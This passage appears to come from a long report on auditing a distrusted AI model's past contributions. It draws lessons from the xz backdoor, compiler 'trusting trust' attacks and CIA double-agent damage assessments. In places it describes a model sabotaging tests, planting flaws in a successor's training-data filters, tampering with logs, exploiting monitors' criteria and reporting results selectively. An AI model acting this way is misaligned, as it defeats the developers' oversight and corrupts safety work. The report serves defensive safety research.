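| Any one of E1, E2 and F1 | {T}, {H} | {H} remains, so S survives |
| All of E1, E2 and F1 | {T, H} | Nothing remains |
| Either test, together with F1 | {T} | Nothing remains |

In the last row, E1 with F1 needs only T, while E2 with F1 needs both T and H. The system drops the larger set because T alone is enough. All three rows have the same dependency graph and the same seven tainted items. De Kleer's version also lets a developer check in advance which of its conclusions would lose their support if it stopped trusting a given model.

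E2 is still a sound test of B, even though B is tainted, because the test's reliability comes from the people who wrote it and doesn't depend on who built the model being tested. However, if A had seen E2's questions before it made D1, it could have trained B to pass. Doyle's system can handle this, since a reason may also list beliefs that must be out. The developer can enter "B passed E2" as support for S that holds only as long as nobody has grounds to think that A saw the test. S does not cover C, because nobody has run E2 on C.

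The program does all this instantly. Entering the reasons is the difficult part, because someone has to decide whether E2 alone would have been convincing. A team that has just lost two of its three sources of evidence will be tempted to say yes, so it is better to record the answer while the team still trusts all three.

### Where the records run out

Everything so far depends on someone having recorded the use of a contribution, and people often use things without acknowledging them. AI systems do too. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) show this in *ProvenAI* with a question-answering system that reads ten passages and cites up to two. They removed one passage at a time and checked whether the answer or the citations changed. In one example, a cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited passages altered the output. The citations were clearly a poor guide to which passages mattered,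 although the exact count means little because the threshold labels roughly half of the passages influential by design.

An investigator can repeat this experiment on a program, but not on an engineer who read one of the distrusted model's scripts and later wrote something similar. Comparing later code with the model's saved outputs will find copied text but miss an approach that somebody rewrote from memory.

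Advice the AI gave in conversation is even harder to trace. Zhou and Yu acknowledge that their system cannot observe what a person pastes directly into an outside model. The logs in the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues recorded commands and file changes but not the researcher's conversations with coding agents. A company that runs its own models can do better by keeping every conversation. After losing trust in a model, it could list everyone who asked that model about, say, the design of E2. Such conversations would call into question whether E2 is untainted. The records would show what advice people received, but not whether they followed it or still believe it.

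A model can also mislead by leaving results out. If it runs 150 experiments and reports only the best one, the report may be accurate and still give a false impression. The machines that ran the experiments usually keep their own list of jobs, so an investigator can compare the number of runs with the number of reported results. Ding and colleagues check whether published systems disclose how they selected their results. Such disclosure would at least let readers make the same comparison. An experiment the model decided not to run appears in neither the job list nor the report. The best chance of noticing it is to compare the work with a plan somebody else wrote beforehand.

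Finally, the distrusted model may have written the logs. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that changing, deleting or inserting an entry breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials the system detected every alteration. But it only protects entries after they are written, and it assumes that they were accurate. If a model writes "ran the full test suite" when it ran half, the chain will preserve the false statement. Someone who controls the storage could also alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept elsewhere.

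OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter their own message logs, and Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against tampering. It is safer to have software outside the model's control do the recording. Souza and colleagues do part of this by automatically capturing prompts and responses as each call is made. If the model also keeps its own notes, an investigator can compare them with the software's record and start by reading the places where they disagree.

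## How is the whole record of a once trusted contributor audited?

In March 2024, software developers had to work out how much damage a trusted contributor had done to xz Utils, a compression package that almost every Linux system includes. The contributor, a volunteer who used the name Jia Tan, had worked on the package for over two years. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Lasse Collin, the longtime maintainer, named Tan as a maintainer in November 2022, and a month later Tan was merging changes directly.

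On March 29, 2024, the engineer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, catalogued as CVE-2024-3094. On certain Linux systems, it let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login service. Tan had also done a great deal of useful work, and at first nobody could tell it apart from the malicious work.

Even the size of Tan's record was unclear. *The XZ Utils backdoor*, defected's guide to a tool that looks for odd patterns in commit histories, counts 450 commits under Tan's name. Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, counted at least 750 commits or other contributions. He included everything added after Tan gained direct access, because from then on Tan could have added changes under other people's names.

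### How far back to go

Distributions, the projects that package software for Linux users, first returned to an older version. Debian's package tracker shows that 5.6.0 had reached Debian's testing version on March 5. Debian's *stable changelog* dates the return to 5.4.5 to March 28, a day before the public disclosure. Debian labelled the replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5" because an update normally needs a higher version number than the package it replaces.

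But Tan had packaged and signed 5.4.5 too. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a developer called the downgrade to 5.4.5 an emergency stop-gap, because nobody yet knew everything the malicious code did or whether Tan had planted something earlier. Gentoo, another distribution, had gone back to 5.4.2, the last release in that series that Collin had packaged himself.

Hess went further in Debian bug 1068024, asking for a version with none of Tan's changes. He suggested 5.3.1, with later security fixes added back. People in the thread pointed out that other packages already used functions introduced after 5.3.1. One of those packages was dpkg, the program that installs Debian's software, so a careless downgrade could have broken the tool needed to repair the damage.

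Rolling back to a much older version meant rebuilding far more software. The maintainers of MacPorts, a software collection for Apple computers, compared the options on Joshua Root's ticket *xz @5.6.1 reportedly backdoored*. Reverting xz from 5.6.1 to 5.4.6 meant rebuilding two other packages, because the bad version had been available for only a couple of days. Going back before 5.4 could mean rebuilding as many as 81.

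The Julia programming language's community let users choose between two versions of xz. The default stayed at 5.4.6, which Tan had signed and in which nobody had found a flaw. A forum thread, *PSA: backdoor in xz-utils*, explained how to install 5.2.5, which had no commits by Tan, with one later security fix added. Some users thought no audit would be enough. In *Current unavoidable use of xz utils in Gentoo*, Chapman (2024) doubted that he could ever trust a codebase again after a malicious person had been one of its main maintainers for years.

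Debian never made the deeper revert. It kept 5.4.5 until June 15, when it adopted Collin's cleaned release.

### Reading the commits

Collin published a first draft of his review on April 15 and the finished version on May 29, the same day as the clean version 5.6.2. These dates come from *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), which he wrote under his username. His review notes are on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes xz. They go month by month from December 2022 to March 2024, and he wrote "OK" next to most commits.

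Collin found plenty of ordinary mistakes, including a memory leak and a copying error. In January 2023, Tan introduced a bug while fixing a minor problem with file suffixes, and it lasted until November. Tan might have planted a mistake like this, but Collin saw nothing sinister in it, and he had discussed many of the changes with Tan as they were made.

Collin also reduced the amount he had to read. He confirmed that the changes in the older branches were faithful copies from the main branch, so he only needed to review the main branch closely. Where Tan had moved the same code around several times, Collin reviewed the final result. To check the translations, he regenerated the compiled files from their sources and compared them with the ones Tan had shipped.

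His review identified the commits that prepared, added and updated the backdoor between January and March 2024. He also found a second piece of sabotage. The xz build script tries to compile a few lines of code to check whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Tan had put a stray period in those lines, so they failed to compile and the build left the protection out. Collin repaired the check on March 30, and Velvindron (2024) reported the repair the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

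Tan had put the code that activated the backdoor only in the release archives, the packaged copies that distributions download, so reading the repository alone could not have exposed the whole backdoor. Collin compared the repository with the archives of the five earlier releases that Tan had packaged, and found nothing malicious. An AI developer would similarly need to compare a dataset that a distrusted model produced with the script on file, since the model may have run a different script.

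Access records limited the scope of the search. On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, advised against trusting even the older archives on the project's website, because Tan could have replaced them. Collin later explained that Tan could access only what the project hosted on GitHub, and that Collin alone had controlled the main website and its repositories. A developer auditing a model needs equally good records of which systems the model could change.

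Names on commits were less reliable. Collin saw no sign of forged authorship, but he and Tan had sometimes agreed to enter work under each other's names. Some outsiders had treated the time zone on one such commit as a clue, but Collin could explain it from memory. Still, he was reviewing work he had approved or helped write, and he had trusted Tan throughout. He also left the .github directory, which holds project settings and automation, out of the review.

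The emergency response made the evidence harder to use. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and took the repositories offline, so *xz backdoor github* reconstructed Tan's activity from an independent log of public GitHub events. GitHub restored Collin's account on April 2 and the repositories by April 9. It also closed the project's open pull requests (proposed changes) and recorded Collin as the person who closed them. Collin accidentally deleted two harmless commits by Tan from a related project. Anyone preserving a distrusted model's records should copy them before locking accounts or cleaning up.

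The XZ project kept the malicious files in its history rather than drop eight commits to erase them. The files did nothing without the activating code, and keeping them left the record intact. *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* (Larabel, 2024) reported that Sam James had joined Collin as a supporting maintainer.

### Following the damage outward

Cleaning xz did nothing to secure software that other people had built while the bad version was on their machines. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided to delete and rebuild every package for its next release that had been built after February 26, the date it gave for the malicious code's arrival. It rebuilt them in newly created build environments. Canonical's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) announced that the beta release would move back a week, from April 4 to April 11. Brian Murray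 of Canonical cited the complicated way packages depend on and link to one another, according to OMG! Ubuntu's *ubuntu 24 04 beta delayed*.

Rebuilding everything took little work because Canonical still trusted the source code of the other packages and only had to run the builds again. Canonical also didn't have to decide which packages the backdoor could have reached. But the approach depended on the cutoff date. Debian's advisory, quoted in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* (Daniel Richard G., 2024), described packages from as early as February 1 as compromised, and Collin later found the first preparatory commit in January. An AI developer might only be able to estimate when a model made its first bad contribution, and would do better to choose a cutoff date that is too early than one that is too late.

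Debian also had to consider the machines that build its packages. Bastian (2024), in *xz backdoor*, warned that nobody knew whether those machines had been compromised. Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, tested this by rebuilding recent security updates, and every package he tried matched the official copy bit for bit. A signed build record can identify who built a package, but an independent rebuild checks that the package is what its sources should produce.

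Progress Linux, a small distribution, found no sign of compromise in its audit, but it still wiped servers, set up a new machine with no network connection, and used that machine to make new security keys.

Investigators also had to look at Tan's work elsewhere. Tan had contributed to libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files, and one change had made the way it displayed file names and error messages less safe. Ed Maste wrote a patch to restore the safer code on the day of the disclosure, and the Guix distribution copied his patch (*libarchive remove potential backdoor.patch*, Maste, 2024). The library's maintainers then began reviewing all of Tan's contributions. A commenter on Gentoo's bug tracker agreed with an outside assessment that the flaw was minor and unsuitable for large-scale attacks. Patches naming Tan as a maintainer had also reached a testing branch of the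 Linux kernel, but not the main one, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

Joerg (2024), in *Switching away from XZ*, objected that developers were accusing anyone who had merged one of Tan's commits of being a plant too. He feared this would drive volunteers away and do more harm. An AI company could make the same mistake with engineers who approved a distrusted model's code, and it would need their help to explain what they had approved.

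Even after all this, the security company Binarly reported in August 2025 that it had found 35 images (packaged copies of a system that other developers can build on) on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. Twelve were old Debian images, and the rest had been built on infected ones. Binarly had scanned only a small part of the site. Debian's maintainers chose to leave their old images up as historical artefacts, arguing that a successful attack through them was very unlikely. In November 2025 six of the twelve tickets on Debian's clean-up list were still open, including two for withdrawing cloud images, though the work may have been done without anyone closing the tickets.

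### Revert everything, or review each change?

The Linux kernel's developers faced this choice in 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately faulty patches to see whether reviewers would notice, and described the experiment in a paper. When more poor patches arrived from the university that April, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman proposed reverting 190 of its earlier commits at once and examining 68 others by hand. Maintainers of individual parts of the kernel objected that many of the commits fixed real bugs, which would return if the commits were reverted.

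Developers then reviewed the university's contributions one by one. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results in May 2021, in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*:

| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Faulty and in need of a fix | 39 |
| Faulty, but already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant to the current code | 12 |
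| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

Four in five of the patches were correct, so reverting them all would have done a lot of damage. The researchers had sent their deliberately faulty patches from Gmail accounts under false names, so a search for university addresses would have missed them. The board examined those patches separately and concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored every invalid one.

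A rough calculation shows when a blanket revert is the better choice. Let *p* be the share of contributions that are bad and *V* the value of keeping a sound one, including whatever people have built on it. Reviewing one contribution costs *r*. A reviewer misses a bad one with probability *m*, and a missed one does harm *H*. Reverting everything loses (1 − *p*)*V* per contribution on average, while reviewing everything costs *r* + *pmH*. Reverting is therefore better when

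(1 − *p*)*V* < *r* + *pmH*.

In the Minnesota case, 64 of the 435 commits, or about 15%, were faulty. But developers familiar with the code could recognise and repair faults of this kind, so reviewing each commit individually made sense.

Sabotage changes the numbers. Suppose a distrusted model planted a flaw in one of its 10,000 contributions. At the 17% detection rate that Shenoy and colleagues found, review would miss the flaw 83% of the time (*m* = 0.83). If review took no effort, reverting everything would be worthwhile only when the missed flaw did about 12,000 times as much harm as a typical sound contribution did good. Few flaws are that harmful, but one that let a dangerous successor model pass its safety tests could be.

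Narrowing the search makes reverting much easier to justify. If investigators can confine the flaw to 100 contributions, reverting is justified when the flaw's harm is at least about 120 times the value of a sound contribution. They might revert everything the model wrote for a safety test but review its work on the company website.

A revert can also be temporary. Debian switched versions within days, which gave Collin two months for his review, and most of Tan's work returned in 5.6.2. Kroah-Hartman had also intended to restore any valid patches after checking them. An AI developer could do the same with monitoring code if it had a working older version, because running no monitor during the review might be worse than running a suspect one.

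### What a random sample can show

A developer with 10,000 contributions to audit may want to read only some of them. Suppose reviewers read 300 chosen at random and find nothing wrong. If 1% of the contributions were bad, the chance of picking 300 good ones would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% are bad, assuming the reviewers would have recognised any bad contribution they read.

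The record could still contain nearly 100 bad contributions. If it contains only one, the sample had a 3% chance of including it. If reviewers recognize a planted flaw only 17% of the time when they read it, the chance of finding it falls to about 0.5%. They would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 contributions to have a 95% chance of even opening the bad one. Sampling can therefore be used to estimate how common careless errors are, but it easily misses sabotage limited to a few contributions.

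The xz case would have been somewhat easier, because eight of roughly 450 commits carried the malicious files. Checking a random tenth of the commits would still have missed all eight about 43% of the time, and the commit with the stray period 90% of the time. No sample of commits could have included the activating code, because it was never committed.

Reviewers would have done better to start with places that rarely get close review and where a small change could do great harm. Tan hid the backdoor in compressed test files, which people cannot read as text, and in build scripts. For a distrusted model, the equivalents might be the scoring code of an evaluation, the filters for a successor's training data, and the settings that determine which transcripts a monitor sees. Reviewers should read all of these and sample the rest at random. Many careless errors in the sample would be a reason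 to extend the full review.

### Tools that hide their own corruption

Cascadian's rebuilds could reveal tampering on Debian's build machines, but not a corrupted compiler that both sides used, because it would produce the same bad file twice. A compiler turns human-readable source code into an executable program that people mostly can't read. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to exploit this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

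1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the new version.
3. The attacker compiles this code once, installs the resulting compiler, and puts the original source code back.

Anyone who later uses the corrupted compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source code gets another corrupted compiler. Reading all the source code would not reveal the corruption, and rebuilding every package, as Canonical did, would not help if it were done with the corrupted compiler.

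Something similar could happen when AI systems build each other's tools. Suppose a distrusted model writes a filter that lets through examples teaching its successor to overlook a certain kind of bad data. When people later find and correct the filter, the fault remains in the successor's weights. If they ask the successor to check their correction, or to write the next filter, it may let the same data through again.

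David A. Wheeler described a test for corrupted compilers in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Call the suspect compiler A and its source code S. The investigator compiles S with an unrelated compiler, T, to produce a new compiler, X. T generates different machine code from A, so X and A won't be identical files, but if A is uncorrupted, both should behave as S specifies. The investigator then compiles S again with X and compares the result with what A produces from S. These two files should match exactly. Any difference needs an explanation, though the cause could be harmless, such as a timestamp.

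T can have bugs or even its own backdoor, as long as it doesn't carry the same hidden change as A. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted, and it caught the corrupted one. A match shows only that a compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code.

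Wheeler's exact comparison is rarely possible for a neural network, since retraining with different tools seldom gives identical weights. A looser version could still help check the tools a model wrote. If the model wrote a scoring program, people or an unrelated model could write a second one from the same specification and run both on the same transcripts. Where the scores differ, someone should find out why. Matching scores would be weaker evidence than identical files, because a planted flaw might affect only a kind of transcript that nobody thought to include.

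Another solution is to stop relying on an inherited compiler. The GNU Guix project reported in 2023 that it could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check byte by byte. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on, up to a modern compiler. Users still have to trust the existing Linux kernel and hardware that the builds run on.

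An AI developer could similarly start from a small set of human-written tests and scoring code that its staff can read in full. They could use these to check a simple grader, then use the grader alongside their own reading to check a larger tool. Extending this process to a frontier model would be hard, because nobody can read all of its training data.

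## How do intelligence services assess the damage done by a double agent?

Lasse Collin could read every commit that Jia Tan had made to xz. An intelligence service that discovers a traitor rarely has a comparable list of what he did, and some of the people who could supply one work for the other side. It still estimates the harm, in a *damage assessment*. The traitor may be a *mole*, who works inside one service while secretly serving another, or a *double agent*, who pretends to spy for one service while another decides what he reports. If a mole names the people who spy for his service, the other side can turn them into double agents, which makes their later reports suspect even though the mole never handled those reports.

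The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the directive in June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*.

A damage assessment has a different purpose from a criminal inquiry, in which prosecutors have to prove that a particular person committed particular offences. Under the directive, agencies must start an assessment even if they only suspect a compromise that might harm national security, and must estimate both actual and potential damage. They must also avoid unduly interfering with a prosecution.

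Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. In March 1994 the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that one senior official was overseeing the damage assessment while the CIA's Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, ran a separate inquiry. The Justice Department had pressed the Senate not to investigate independently because it feared jeopardising the prosecution. Ames pleaded guilty that April, and the damage assessment took until October 1995.

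### What the assessors ask

The directive requires assessors to identify the compromised material, including sources and methods, and explain how the compromise happened and how long it lasted. They also estimate the harm, look for foreign involvement and for weaknesses that made the compromise possible, and warn where more damage could follow. A separate *equity review* may list what the service lost, where the lost material came from and which programs it could affect, without analysing the harm. For an AI developer, the dependency graph would serve as the equity review, and the damage assessment would involve judging what each dependency means.

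The directive mostly covers leaked secrets. The Ames case showed that assessors also have to ask what information the adversary fed to the agency and who relied on it. Together, the directive and the case give five questions that apply fairly directly to AI.

| Question about the agent | Equivalent for a distrusted model |
|---|---|
| What did the agent have access to? | The files, tests, monitors and conversations it could read or change |
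| What did the agent pass on? | Anything it sent to outsiders, other AI agents or later models |
| What did the agent feed in? | The code, data, scores and conclusions that others used |
| Which decisions relied on it? | Model releases, safety cases and choices of training method |
| What must the service now assume lost? | Tests whose answers the model saw and monitors whose blind spots it learned |

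Assessors generally treat any file that a mole could have opened as compromised unless they have good evidence that he didn't open it. An AI developer should do the same with human-written tests that the distrusted model could have read.

### Ninety-five reports

In 1985 Ames gave the KGB, the Soviet security service, the names of the CIA's most valuable Soviet agents. The KGB executed several of them. Because Ames had also revealed how the CIA handled and checked its agents, the KGB was well placed to pass selected material to Washington through agents it controlled.

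The assessment team examined the agents first, then their reports. It sorted the agents into three groups: those Ames admitted betraying but who had continued to report, those he might have betrayed or helped the KGB identify, and those who seemed to have escaped betrayal. The team treated the first group's reports as suspect, argued at length over the second's, and accepted the third's with some reservations.

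The worst finding was that CIA officers had sent out some of their most sensitive reports without telling readers that they knew or suspected the sources were under KGB control. John Deutch (1995), the agency's director, announced this in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Hitz found that the CIA had suspected that some sources were tainted as early as 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the agents Ames had named. Yet it did little to check whether its other Soviet sources were telling the truth.

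*CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reports figures that Deutch released that December. The CIA had sent out 35 reports from known double agents without proper warning, and another 60 from agents it only suspected. The team had identified about 900 reports from the period.

Even the counts were disputed. Deutch said that three of the 95 reports had reached the president. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said that 11 reached presidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995). Specter also said that one officer had passed on double agents' information 27 times without disclosing the source, up from the 16 times officials had reported the week before. The total of 95 may be too low, because Specter and Senator Bob Kerrey said that the CIA had not fully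 reviewed every report containing information from KGB double agents.

The effect of the reports was even harder to determine. Specter at first claimed disinformation about Soviet weapons had led the United States to waste billions of dollars. Larry Combest, his counterpart in the House, argued that the material was genuine and that the KGB had sent it to make its agents look credible. Deutch took a position between them, saying the effect on weapons programs ranged from negligible to "measurable but only on the margin" and that the team had found no major case in which the Soviets had manoeuvred American arms control negotiators into a concession.

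Preliminary studies by the State and Defense departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any policy, doctrinal or budgetary decision. A decision to build a fighter aircraft takes years and draws on many sources, so losing one report will seldom overturn it. But a series of reports can make everyone in the discussion somewhat more worried about Soviet aircraft, and Deutch acknowledged that the tainted reporting had helped to frame the debate. Similarly, an AI developer's staff might correctly say that no release decision depended on a particular paper by the distrusted model, even though the model's papers had convinced them over several months that a certain danger was small.

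Some CIA officers reportedly thought they had already screened out the disinformation, so they saw no need for a warning. Without one, readers couldn't judge the reports for themselves or revisit them when doubts grew. By the time Deutch acted, 11 of the 12 officers whom Hitz held responsible had retired.

### Why accurate reports prove so little

The KGB also sent the CIA a double agent to protect Ames. Alexander Orleans reconstructed the case from public sources in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025). In May 1987 a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov approached the head of the CIA's Moscow station on an overnight train and offered to spy. The CIA called him GTPROLOGUE. He supplied three kinds of information:

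1. He described his job accurately, and handed over recent surveillance photographs of the station chief and his wife.
2. He warned that the KGB would soon send a series of false volunteers to waste the CIA's time. They duly arrived over the following months.
3. He provided a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources arrested in 1985 and 1986, and explained that the KGB had caught them through brilliant surveillance and the CIA's own carelessness.

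Only the explanation was false. The CIA could check the list of arrests against its own losses, but the list would have been just as accurate if a mole had betrayed everyone on it. The KGB itself sent the false volunteers its agent had predicted, so their arrival was not independent evidence for the agent's story, although it looked like stronger evidence than the list. Similarly, a distrusted model could predict that a successor will pass a test and then write training data that makes it pass.

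Intelligence services call information released for this purpose *feed material*. The United States prepared it too. According to the National Security Archive, a board set up for deception processed it for double agents, among other jobs. Some of the material has to be true and valuable, or the other side will stop reading it.

Checking a double agent's reports is informative only if he couldn't predict which ones would be checked. Suppose he lies in 5% of his reports and doesn't know which ones the CIA can verify. If the CIA checks 20 at random, all 20 will be accurate about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If he does know, he can tell the truth in those 20 and lie elsewhere, so all 20 will be accurate. Their accuracy would then be no evidence about the rest, so each important report needs support from a source the other side doesn't control.

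The CIA also relied on a rule of thumb that the KGB would not use a staff officer as a false volunteer. In a 1971 study, CIA officer Burton Gerber had found that the KGB did not do so in any of the cases he examined, presumably because a real defection would have been too damaging. His colleagues gradually came to treat this finding as a general rule, although nothing public suggests that Gerber did. But Zhomov was a staff officer, and Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about the rule. Developers should expect a model that has read its monitors' criteria to exploit them in the same way.

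Zhomov chose when to make contact and never sat through a long debriefing. Some CIA managers resisted asking him hard questions in case it would "make him mad". In 1990 the five people at headquarters with access to the case took informal votes after each exchange, and a majority judged him genuine in only about half of them. They gave up that July, when he failed to appear for an escape they had arranged. By then his warnings had apparently led the CIA to discard reporting from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine volunteer.

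### Havana's agents, and Havana's analyst

A service can also be wrong about nearly all its sources in a country at once. In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and told the CIA that almost all the Cubans it thought it had recruited were working for Havana. Their reports may have supported each other for years, but only because the same people supervised them. Agreement between copies of one AI model is weak evidence for a similar reason, since the copies are not independent of each other.

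Ana Montes presented a different problem because she wrote analysis herself. She spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001, and rose to become the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military. The Defense Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2005, concentrating on how Montes entered the agency and why it took so long to catch her. She had passed a polygraph in 1994, and security officers interviewed her in 1996 after a colleague became suspicious, but they dropped the matter. The heavily redacted public version of the review does not establish how far she distorted American analysis.

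The argument mostly concerns a 1998 assessment that concluded Cuba's armed forces posed a negligible threat to the United States. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said in 2002 that Montes had helped draft it. He called it unbalanced and said Cuban espionage was a major reason. But several agencies had agreed on the text, and Cuba's forces had clearly shrunk after the Soviet Union stopped paying for them. A new team could reach the main conclusion without using anything Montes wrote. It would have more trouble checking her choices of emphasis, such as which Cuban activities deserved only a sentence.

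The sources behind the analysis were also in doubt. Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised all the programs that collected intelligence on Cuba. If so, Havana could have shaped what American analysts saw before they began to write, and having someone other than Montes redo the analysis from the same sources would not have been enough to correct it.

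### The recall that arrived too late

The source known as Curveball was a fabricator, not a double agent. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, and he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The DIA distributed almost 100 of his reports in 2000 and 2001. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, reported in 2005 that American agencies had depended on him for virtually all their information about the mobile laboratories. His reports were the basis for a confident judgement in the national intelligence estimate of October 2002.

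Another source, a defector linked to an Iraqi exile group, seemed to support him. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice warning that this defector was making things up. But the agencies did not properly withdraw his reporting, and the October estimate still used it. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described four sources on the laboratories to the UN Security Council. The first was Curveball, and the fourth was this defector.

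American forces then found two suspicious trailers in Iraq. In May 2003, the CIA and DIA published a paper identifying them as mobile weapons plants, partly because they resembled Curveball's descriptions. His claims had therefore influenced how the agencies interpreted evidence that didn't come from him. Later investigators concluded that the trailers were probably for filling weather balloons with hydrogen.

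The CIA didn't interview Curveball until March 2004. It recalled his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq. Some analysts had kept defending him well after the evidence turned against him. Recalling a report does little for people who are reading an estimate based on it. Someone has to find those estimates, reopen their conclusions, and re-examine later evidence that analysts interpreted with the bad reports in mind. Similarly, an AI developer withdrawing an evaluation produced by a distrusted model would have to notify everyone who had cited the score or used it to interpret another result.

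### Suspecting everyone

A service that has learned not to trust accurate reports can become far too suspicious. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and he convinced James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence. Another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, contacted the CIA in June 1962 and defected in early 1964. Many at the agency thought he was one of the false defectors Golitsyn had predicted. The CIA held Nosenko without trial for more than three years, much of that time in solitary confinement, before deciding in 1968 that he was genuine. Tennent Bagley, his first case officer, continued to argue that he was not.

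Almost any fact about Nosenko could be made to fit the theory that he was a Soviet plant. At the time of his defection, 51 of the Soviet intelligence officers he had named were working abroad, and 41 of those were already known or suspected. A sceptic could conclude that he was giving away very little, while someone inclined to believe him could reply that independent evidence supported most of what he said. If investigators treat good information as bait and poor information as deception, nothing a source says can clear him.

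A better approach is to ask what the other side would refuse to give up. According to Orleans, Zhomov never again supplied anything that was certain to hurt the KGB after his early reports, and he was evasive about things he should have known. Neither fact would have been conclusive, since real agents can be evasive too, but both were more informative than another accurate report about something the CIA already knew.

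The suspicion damaged CIA operations. Gerber's 1971 study also re-examined sources and volunteers whom Angleton had condemned as plants, and concluded that most had probably been genuine. Paul Redmond, a later head of counterintelligence, recalled that Angleton's staff had paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc. He thought the reaction in the mid-1970s was just as harmful, because it destroyed counterintelligence at the CIA and let spies go unnoticed. Officers refused to believe that their own sources could be under hostile control, particularly when promotions were at stake, and this attitude still prevailed when Ames began selling secrets.

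An AI company could make both mistakes. After a serious incident, it might throw out years of sound safety research, find that it could not work without AI, and then start accepting results with too little checking. Judging each contribution separately would help prevent this, especially if the people deciding had no stake in keeping the work.

### Where an AI differs from a spy

A developer should usually have much better records than the CIA had. On one assignment, Ames gave the KGB a pile of documents that Deutch estimated at 15 to 20 feet high, and investigators had to work out afterwards what else he might have taken. A developer may be able to retrieve every prompt, response and file-access record, and could then often determine exactly what the AI had accessed.

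The developer can also question the model again. CIA officers couldn't make Zhomov relive the night on the train, but a developer that keeps a model's weights can put a thousand copies in the same situation and change one detail at a time. The copies won't remember earlier interviews, so they can't adjust their stories to match, though they may still recognise that they are being tested. A model's explanation of why it did something months ago, in a session it can't remember, is weaker evidence than what it does when somebody recreates the session.

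The comparison is least reliable on motive. The KGB wanted to protect Ames, and anyone who had known that could have guessed that Zhomov would lie about the arrests. The CIA's managers accepted him partly because even a false agent would show them what the KGB wanted to hide. A distrusted model may have had no single motive. It might have cheated on one task for a higher score, made an honest mistake on another, and sabotaged a third, so the motive behind one bad contribution may not help predict the next.

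A model also gives up less than a double agent's handlers do to maintain its cover. The KGB had to give away real secrets to make its agents believable, and its officers were so afraid of being punished for releasing too much that they released few. This gave the CIA a chance to notice that something was missing. A model that intends to sabotage one test loses nothing by doing excellent work on a hundred others, since the developer asked it to do that work well.

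## When does work derived from a tainted source have to be thrown out?

An intelligence service can decide in private how much of a double agent's reporting to keep, but courts have to rule on tainted evidence in public, by rules that will also bind later cases. American judges have spent a century working out what to do with evidence that police would not have found without breaking the law. They start from the *exclusionary rule*, under which prosecutors generally can't use evidence against a person if officers obtained it by violating that person's constitutional rights.

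In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court extended the rule to evidence derived from an illegal search. Federal officers had raided a company's office without authority and taken its papers. A judge ordered the papers returned, but prosecutors had already made copies and used them to identify which originals to subpoena. The Court refused to enforce the subpoenas. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes added that the government could still prove the facts in the papers if it learned of them from an independent source. *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about illegal wiretaps, gave the doctrine its name, *fruit of the poisonous tree*.

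The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) shows how far the exclusionary rule reaches. Narcotics agents in San Francisco arrested a man who had heroin and said he had bought some from "Blackie Toy", the owner of a laundry. They had no warrant and only that vague tip when they broke into James Wah Toy's living quarters behind his laundry and arrested him in his bedroom. Toy told them about Johnny Yee, who handed over heroin and said that Toy and Wong Sun had supplied it. The agents then arrested Wong Sun, also unlawfully.

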